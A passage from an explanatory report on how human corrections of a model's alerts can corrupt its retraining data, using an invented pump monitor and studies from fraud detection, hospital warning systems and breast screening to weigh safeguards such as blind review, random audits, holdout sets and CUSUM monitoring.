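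Selective labels can therefore be very useful if the aim is to fill a short list of alerts. *Enhancing Financial Fraud Detection with Human-in-the-Loop Feedback and Feedback Propagation* (2024) also found that human labels raised AUC by an average of 7.24% on one fraud dataset and 5.32% on another. Neither result shows that a model trained on such labels would find kinds of fraud that no reviewer has seen.

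Statisticians have a standard correction for unrepresentative samples, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried it. Each reviewed payment gets the weight

w = P(reviewed) / P(reviewed | this payment).

If investigators review 1% of all payments but have a 50% chance of reviewing a very suspicious one, that payment gets a weight of 0.02. A payment with only a 0.5% chance of review gets a weight of 2. The correction makes the sample look more like ordinary payments by reducing the influence of the likely frauds, and the model performed worse with it. The same method worked when the researchers picked the training payments at random from those above €500, because selection then did not depend on how fraudulent a payment looked.

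Nobody reviews the windows that the pump monitor doesn't flag. If it never flags a kind of fault, the reviewed sample contains no examples of that fault, and reweighting the sample can't correct for this. Card companies also have customers who report fraud that the model missed. A breakdown may reveal a missed pump fault, but a crew could also replace the bearing in a routine overhaul without anyone connecting the replacement to the earlier data.

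Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out how far a model can drift when some of its training labels come from earlier versions of itself. In each round, the training data gain m cases with human labels and k cases with the model's own labels. The researchers follow a chosen statistic, which for the pumps could be the share of windows labelled faulty. If the trained model's labels never differ from its training data on this statistic by more than δ on average, then the total drift is at most

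((m + k) / m) · δ,

however many rounds there are.

Suppose that people check 1,010 of the 10,100 pump windows each month and that δ is 0.1 percentage points. The multiplier is 10, so the share of windows that the model labels faulty can drift by at most one percentage point from its true value of 1%. If people check no windows, there is no limit on the drift. If they check only 101, the multiplier is 100 and the limit is ten percentage points, which is too wide to be useful when the true share is 1%.

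The 580 flags that operators review do not count towards m, because the theorem requires the human-labelled cases to be a random sample and the flags are not. The theorem also assumes that the distribution of the measurements stays the same over time, but it will change as pumps wear out.

The size of δ depends on how the model treats ambiguous cases. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs of women who could be either doctors or nurses, in a dataset with twice as many nurses as doctors. A model that always chooses the more likely label calls all of them nurses, and the doctors gradually disappear as the model is retrained on those labels. A model that labels a random two thirds as nurses keeps the original proportion.

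A detector with a fixed threshold behaves like the model that always chooses the more likely label. If a certain faint vibration means a fault one time in three, the detector may never flag it, and all of those faults then enter the training data as normal. Not every system drifts badly. In the researchers' experiments, an image classifier stayed stable under feedback, while gender bias grew in a model that labelled people's roles in photographs.

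### Evidence from systems in use

Nearly all of these results come from replaying old data under assumed behaviour. Adam and colleagues cite one exception, an analysis of the Zestimate, the house price estimate on the American property website Zillow. The analysis found that the model amplified errors in house prices, particularly by inflating prices when its estimates were too high. Sellers and buyers can see a Zestimate before they agree on a price, much as a pump operator sees the flag before giving a verdict.

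The closest study of a warning system in use concerns CHARTwatch, which St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto introduced in October 2020 to predict when patients on its medical wards would deteriorate. The hospital needed to decide whether to retrain it. In a research poster, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and reviewed the patients' charts. The clinicians answered "expected" for 36 alerts, "agree" for 30 and "disagree" for 34. Clinical action was more common when they agreed.

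Unlike the doctors in the harshest intensive-care simulations, these clinicians clearly did not follow every alert. But the survey recorded their opinions, not whether each alert was right, so it can't show what share of false alarms they accepted.

The team then simulated retraining, using settings based on its observations. The real use of CHARTwatch was closest to a scenario in which 10% of correct alerts prevented the patient's deterioration. A single retraining changed AUC by less than 2%, but the changes added up over time. At just under 2% each, five retrainings could lower AUC by almost 10%, so a hospital that retrains every month faces a greater risk than one that retrains every few years.

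This effect is much smaller than the one Vaid and colleagues found, even though the assumed intervention rate is twice as high. One likely reason is that CHARTwatch was assumed to catch about 70% of deteriorating patients, compared with 90% in the other simulation, so fewer correct warnings could alter the labels. The neglected patients that Vaid and colleagues added and the different wards and outcomes may also explain part of the difference. The CHARTwatch figure more realistically reflects how people use alerts, but it comes from one hospital, and the retraining was still simulated.

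Colacci and colleagues also tested leaving out the suspect labels. Before each simulated retraining, they removed every patient who had triggered an alert and then not deteriorated, because the alert might have been the reason. They conclude that this may help to limit the damage. However, it discards a lot of useful data when a system raises many false alarms. If the pump plant used breakdowns as its labels and removed every flagged window without a breakdown, it would lose all the faults that its crews had prevented, along with the 500 false alarms, which are the normal examples most needed to train the next model.

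## What keeps corrections from corrupting the model?

A correction passes through several stages between the operator's click and the next version of the model, and engineers can check it at each one. Every check takes time, leaves less data or reduces speed. Some remedies that work well for predicting hospital deaths would remove most of the examples an anomaly detector needs.

### Judging the data before seeing the verdict

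The earliest safeguard is to ask for a person's judgement before showing the model's. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labelled excerpts from community conversations by theme, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. People adopted so many of the suggestions that the mix of labels changed significantly. The language model then appeared to perform better when scored against labels from people who had seen its suggestions than against labels from people working alone.

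Choosing a theme is partly a matter of opinion, so suggestions probably affect pump labels most when those also require judgement, such as how severe a fault is or where it starts. Suggestions have less influence on whether someone labels a bearing as cracked, at least after the casing has been opened.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a labelling project in which annotators saw the model's answer only after making an initial judgement. Seeing the answer was still useful, because the model sometimes caught examples that people had overlooked.

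An operator on shift can't judge the readings without knowing the model's verdict, because the flag is the reason for looking at the pump. A maintenance engineer could review the raw readings the next day without seeing the score. The engineer's list would have to mix flagged and unflagged windows, because a list of only flagged windows would reveal the verdict. Reviewing the invented pump monitor's 580 monthly flags and as many unflagged windows, at a minute each, would take over 19 hours. A random tenth would take about two. In their 2022 paper, Adam and colleagues recommend a similar sample for hospitals, with clinicians recording an opinion just before and just after they see the prediction. The difference between the two opinions shows how much the prediction influences them, and engineers can leave the cases with unreliable predictions out of retraining.

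Who does the labelling also matters. In the emissions experiment described earlier, Beck and colleagues found that people with a more negative view of AI were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions, although they also rejected more correct ones. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference.

### Blind second readings

A second person can catch the first one's mistakes, but less reliably if they know what the first person decided. In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's X-rays, and a third reader or a group settles any disagreement. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used the records of 1.12 million women to compare second readers who could see the first reader's decision with those who could not.

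At women's first screenings, second readers agreed with a first reader's request for further tests 74.7% of the time when they could see that decision and 69.8% when they could not. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, the second asked for tests in about 2.3% of cases, whether or not they could see the first decision. Seeing the first decision seems to have made second readers more likely to agree that something was wrong, but no more likely to agree that nothing was. If pump reviewers behave the same way, seeing that a colleague has confirmed an alarm will lead them to accept more false alarms.

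When the first reader's decision was hidden from the second reader, 22.1% of the women called back had cancer, compared with 20.6% when it was visible. The readers found about as many cancers either way. Part of the difference in percentages may come from the screening centres, because first readers also called back fewer women where the second reader was blinded, and blinding can't explain that.

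A second reading brings extra work as well as a gain. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* found that adding a blinded reader in a Dutch programme raised cancers detected from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screenings, and the share of women called back from 3.0% to 3.6%. That is seven or eight more women called back for each extra cancer detected.

In the pump room, suppose that two readers each wrongly reject a tenth of the 80 flagged faults and wrongly accept a tenth of the 500 false alarms, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They would both reject about one real fault and both accept about five false alarms. They would disagree on about 104 flags, and a crew would have to inspect those pumps. But if neither reader can recognise a seal leak, they will agree on the wrong answer and no crew will inspect the pump.

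### Holding corrections before they reach the training set

The separate approval for training labels, described earlier, needs a rule for which labels to admit. One possible rule is to admit a label only if an inspection or a blind second reading supports it.

This rule can itself bias the training set. Crews inspect the pumps whose flags operators accepted, so rejections are harder to verify than confirmations. If engineers admit only verified labels, the training set will contain few of the false alarms that the model most needs to learn from. The random inspections suggested earlier for measuring operators' accuracy would also help with this. The careful operator in the previous section rejected 458 flags in a month, so checking a tenth of them would take about 46 visits.

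Holding labels also gives engineers time to notice that too many come from one account. Anyone who marked 100 normal windows as missed faults would double the number of faults in the month's data. The damage to the model would be the same whether the cause was a stolen password, a resentful employee, a badly worded bulk instruction or a misunderstanding.

A plant can limit each account's share of the fault labels, and of the rejections, in a training round and send the excess to a reviewer. Engineers can also retrain the model with one account's labels left out at a time and see which predictions change. Neither measure fully protects the model. A limit holds back the labels of the most diligent operator as well as those of a malicious one, and someone who stays just below it can still do harm over many months or through several accounts. So the plant also needs a test set that ordinary accounts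 cannot change.

### Removing suspect labels

Adam and colleagues tried several remedies in their intensive-care simulations. Their benchmark was an ideal method that removes exactly the corrupted cases, which no real hospital could identify. In the 2020 study, Adam and colleagues compared it with three practical methods:

- Drop every new case that the model had flagged.
- Drop surplus deaths at random. If 100 deaths per 1,000 patients are normal and the new data contain 280, remove 180 of them.
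- Drop the same kind of surplus, but choose the flagged cases with the lowest scores, on the theory that these are the likeliest mistakes.

Dropping every flagged case came closest to the ideal, and dropping surplus deaths at random was nearly as good. Dropping the low-scoring cases did worse than dropping cases at random. That method assumes that the model's scores are accurate probabilities and that the patients have not changed, and at least one assumption probably failed. It also leaves the most confident false predictions in the data.

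The first method, dropping flagged cases, improved the model's AUC even when the researchers simulated no feedback loop, so part of its benefit may be unrelated to wrong labels.

In 2022, Adam and colleagues tested more sophisticated methods, and dropping every flagged case again did best. The next best gave each training case a weight according to whether learning from it also improved results on clean data. This took the most computation, and it slowed learning when the labels were correct. A cheaper method adjusts the model's probability f during training to

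f′ = α + (1 − α)f,

where α is the known false positive rate. With α at 0.2, a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.6 before the software compares it with the stored label. The adjustment allows for the fact that some stored positives are really negatives, so the model has less reason to become very confident about them. It helped on the hospital data but less on a dataset about people's incomes.

The researchers also tried to find the individual wrong labels, for example by removing one case at a time and checking whether the model improved. On the income data, their methods found random labelling errors better than chance. But on credit records, none of the methods beat chance at finding errors the model had caused. Such errors are hard to spot because they match what the model already predicts.

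### What dropping flagged cases costs an anomaly detector

In the hospital simulation, dropping the flagged patients still leaves some deaths in the new data, because the hospital also recorded the deaths of patients the model missed.

The pump monitor has no such record. Dropping its 580 flagged windows removes 80 of the month's 100 real faults, and the other 20 are in unflagged windows stored as normal. The new data would contain 9,520 windows, all labelled normal, 20 of them wrongly. If the original training set covered a year at the same rates, it had 1,200 faults among 121,200 windows, or 1%. After another year of updates, labelled faults would make up 0.5% of the data, and all of them would be at least a year old.

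A better compromise is to drop only the flags that nobody has verified. If crews inspect a random quarter of the 580 flags, they can expect about 20 faults and 125 false alarms, all correctly labelled. Engineers can then count each inspected flag four times in training to represent the ones they left out. This requires 145 inspections a month, and the sample may still miss a rare kind of fault.

### Fewer false alarms, simpler models and slower updates

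Engineers can also slow the decay by choosing a different model or threshold at the start. On the hospital data, the threshold with the best initial F1 score had a false positive rate of 19%. Adam and colleagues compared it with a threshold that had a slightly lower F1 score but a false positive rate of 9%. Within a few simulated years, the model with fewer false alarms performed better on average. They recommend simulating several rounds of updates on past data and choosing the threshold with the best average result over all the rounds.

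They suggest choosing the model in the same way, which tends to favour simpler ones. Dropout and weight decay, two standard techniques that stop a neural network from fitting its training data too closely, also substantially slowed the model's decay. As the previous section described, frequent updates did more harm than occasional ones only when engineers discarded old data. A plant that keeps its original labels therefore has more freedom over how often it updates the model.

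A higher threshold would make the pump monitor miss more faults, an effect the simulation leaves out. Suppose it halves the false alarms to 250 but cuts the faults flagged from 80 to 65. Operators would have fewer false alarms to accept by mistake, but 35 faults would enter the data as normal instead of 20.

### Random checks of unflagged data

None of these remedies finds the 20 faults among the 9,520 unflagged windows. The direct way to look for them is a random audit, in which someone examines a sample of those windows.

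The audit has to be large. On average, one unflagged window in 476 contains a fault, so about 1,430 windows must be checked to expect to find three faults. At a minute per window, that is 24 hours of work a month, and there is still a 4% chance of finding no faults.

Inverse-probability weighting divides each checked case by its chance of selection. The audit covers 15% of the unflagged windows, so each fault it finds counts as 1/0.15, or about 6.7, and three faults count as 20. The estimate is rough because it depends on so few faults. The monitor's true recall is 80%, but the estimate would be 92% if the audit found only one fault and 71% if it found five. If the model stays the same for a year, a plant could instead check about 120 windows a month and pool the results.

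The reviewer's mistakes can outnumber the real faults. A reviewer who wrongly calls 1% of normal windows faulty will report about 14 false faults along with the three real ones. Someone then has to inspect all 17 pumps before using the audit to correct anything.

Checking more windows just below the threshold would find faults faster. Suppose half of the 20 missed faults are among the 500 highest-scoring unflagged windows. Checking half of those windows and 2% of the rest takes 430 checks and should find about five of these ten faults. In roughly four months out of five, the checks would find none of the other ten. When they did find one, it would count as 50. This weighting makes the estimate right on average, but the estimate is unstable when some windows have a very small chance of being checked.

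Training with weighting made Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' card fraud model worse. Weighting is safer for measuring a model, and it works best when the plant sets the selection probabilities itself and keeps them all above zero.

### Withholding some alerts at random

Some labels disappear because people act on the model's advice. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, studied software that advises doctors against ordering a blood test when it can predict the result confidently. If doctors follow the advice, they skip those tests, and the model can be judged only on the hard cases. In simulations with Stanford hospital data, this made the measured AUROC up to 20% too low, which could lead a hospital to abandon a good model.

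The researchers withhold a random share of the alerts. Doctors order those tests as usual, and if the share is 5%, each result counts 20 times in the calculation. This recovered the true AUROC, though the estimates varied more when the share was smaller. The researchers did not rely on alerts that doctors override on their own initiative, because the doctors' reasons may not be in the records.

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) applies the same principle to retraining. Its example is a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. Successful treatment makes high-risk women look low-risk in the data. The paper proposes giving a random group no score and fitting the next model only to that group. Women in the group receive ordinary care but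 may miss a treatment that the score would have prompted. But if the group is too small, the next score will be less accurate for everyone else.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the total cost of holding some patients back grows no faster than the population to the power of two thirds. Eight times as many patients would then mean at most about four times the cost. They argue that refusing to hold anyone back may be the less ethical choice, because updating the model on treated patients, or never updating it, can leave errors that affect everybody.

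Withholding 5% of the pump monitor's flags would hide about 29 flags a month, four of them for real faults, which is hard to justify for a critical pump. It is also unnecessary in a plant that labels its data by inspection, because a repair doesn't turn a real fault into a false alarm in those labels. Withholding makes more sense where the labels come from breakdowns and a breakdown costs little.

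### Testing a new version before release

Engineers need test labels that no version of the model has influenced. Suppose version 3.3 of the pump monitor finds 10 of the 20 faults that version 3.2 missed. The stored labels mark the windows containing those faults as normal, so a test against them would count all 10 detections as new false alarms.

A clean test set can come from random audits, routine overhauls and blind readings backed by inspection. Engineers should never train on it. They also need to add new cases as the pumps age, because in the simulation described in the previous section, a deteriorating model looked better on old, clean data.

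In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicted weeks with several episodes of very high blood sugar, using data from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. They tested each version of the model in two ways. One test scored every version on the same group of patients, so that differences in the scores came from the model. The other scored each version on the next batch of patients, as in real use.

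Retraining on all past data gave more consistent predictions and a higher average AUC (about 0.65) than retraining on the latest batch alone (0.61). From one version to the next, 0% to 7% of predictions flipped between high risk and low risk. Flips were more common for some groups, including older children and those from poorer households, and the overall AUC did not always reveal this. Any two models with nearly equal performance disagreed on roughly 20% to 32% of predictions.

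A flip rate of 7% would change the verdict on 707 of the pump monitor's monthly windows, more than it flags in total. Retraining is meant to cause some flips, so engineers should count those that fix an error separately from those that introduce one. In the earlier update example, version 3.3 found 15 more seal leaks and nine fewer bearing faults, a net gain of six that involved at least 24 changed verdicts on real faults.

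Many teams first run a new version silently, with nobody acting on its output. This is a good way to compare it with the old version on the same data, but Adam and colleagues point out that a silent trial can't reveal error amplification, because predictions that nobody sees can't influence labels.

Some problems will appear only after release, so engineers should keep the old model and its threshold ready to restore. It helps to agree beforehand on what would trigger a rollback, such as a certain number of missed bearing faults in the audits. Restoring version 3.2 does not remove the labels operators gave while looking at version 3.3's flags. Engineers have to find those labels by the version number in the log and decide whether to keep them.

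### Monitoring a model that changes its own data

Adam and colleagues (2020) propose testing for a feedback loop by comparing the share of recorded positives that the model had flagged before and after deployment. A significant rise suggests that the model's output has begun to influence the labels. In simulations with an initial false positive rate of 5% and 1,000 training cases, the test needed 440 new cases to detect the loop, and the model had barely deteriorated by then. With 100 training cases, it needed 40 new cases, but the false positive rate had already reached 25%.

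In the pump room, this test would trigger a warning in the first month, because the share would jump from the real 80% to the recorded 100%. The warning would be correct, but selective labelling alone can cause it, even if operators never accept a false alarm.

To detect slower changes, engineers need a running total. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up the differences between what they expect and what they observe, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. If they expect the monthly audit to find three missed faults but it finds five, six, five and six, no single month looks alarming. The total surplus, however, grows from two to five, seven and then ten, which would pass a limit of eight in the fourth month.

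Monitoring is difficult because people's responses to the model affect what engineers can observe. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) presents a CUSUM method that follows only untreated patients, whose outcomes the model has not altered. It checks whether patients with a given predicted risk still have the outcome as often as before. The comparison is valid if treatment depends only on the prediction and other recorded facts. It can also work if doctors use unrecorded information, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. In a plant, the untreated cases would be the pumps that nobody repaired. The method could still work if operators chose which pumps to repair by their sound, as long as they did not start doing so more or less often.

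The method also requires separate data for retraining and monitoring. In a test on hospital records, the researchers used 40% of new patients to retrain a model that predicts nausea after surgery and 60% to monitor it. A version that was never retrained set off an alarm in late 2020, after the pandemic had changed both the patients and their care. The retrained version set off none, and its AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.63.

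In simulations, alarms could come late for two reasons. If doctors treat nearly everyone the model rates as high-risk, few untreated high-risk patients remain, and a change that affects only them takes much longer to detect. Retraining also delays alarms, because the model may partly adapt before enough evidence has built up. This is good if the model is adapting to real outcomes, but a pump monitor that adapts to careless labels would look just as stable if the chart used the same labels.

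In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) simulated a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital. They compared a naive monitoring method with six that allow for the model's influence. The naive method detected changes in performance fastest when they affected all patients at once, but it was among the slowest in other cases. The strongest methods checked whether the predictions had become too extreme for any subgroup. Assigning treatment at random helped in some situations and slowed detection in others.

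For a plant, this suggests checking each type of pump and fault separately. But more checks bring more chances of a false warning, and a subgroup check may also react to a small weakness the model had from the start.

### What a falling override rate can show

The log also provides an easily calculated signal, the share of flags that operators reject. Operators who judged every pump flag correctly would reject 86% of them. If the rate later falls to 50%, the model may have improved, but the drop could have other causes.

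| | Better model | Less sceptical operators | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real faults flagged | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| False alarms | 80 | 500 | 40 |
| Flags rejected | 80 of 160 | 290 of 580 | 40 of 80 |
| Override rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Faults not flagged | 20 | 20 | 60 |

The number of flags helps to distinguish these cases. If it is still 580, the model has probably not improved and operators are accepting more false alarms. Inspections would confirm this by finding real faults behind only 80 of the 290 accepted flags. A drop is harder to interpret, because a better model and a less sensitive one both raise fewer flags. An audit of 1,430 unflagged windows would find about three faults if the model had improved and eight or nine if it had become less sensitive.

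Breaking the rejection rate down by alarm type can show where a problem lies. If operators reject nearly every seal-leak flag after an update but treat bearing flags as before, engineers should investigate the seal-leak flags first. The cause may be the model, a sensor, or operators who do not recognise a leak.

Comparisons between operators need more care, because chance alone will spread their override rates from about 80% to 92% even if five people share the month's flags equally and judge them all perfectly. Beck and colleagues suggest watching for reviewers who accept or reject everything. On the pump monitor, accepting all of a day's 19 flags is far more suspicious than rejecting them all, because on about one day in 17 every flag will be a false alarm and a careful operator will rightly reject all 19.
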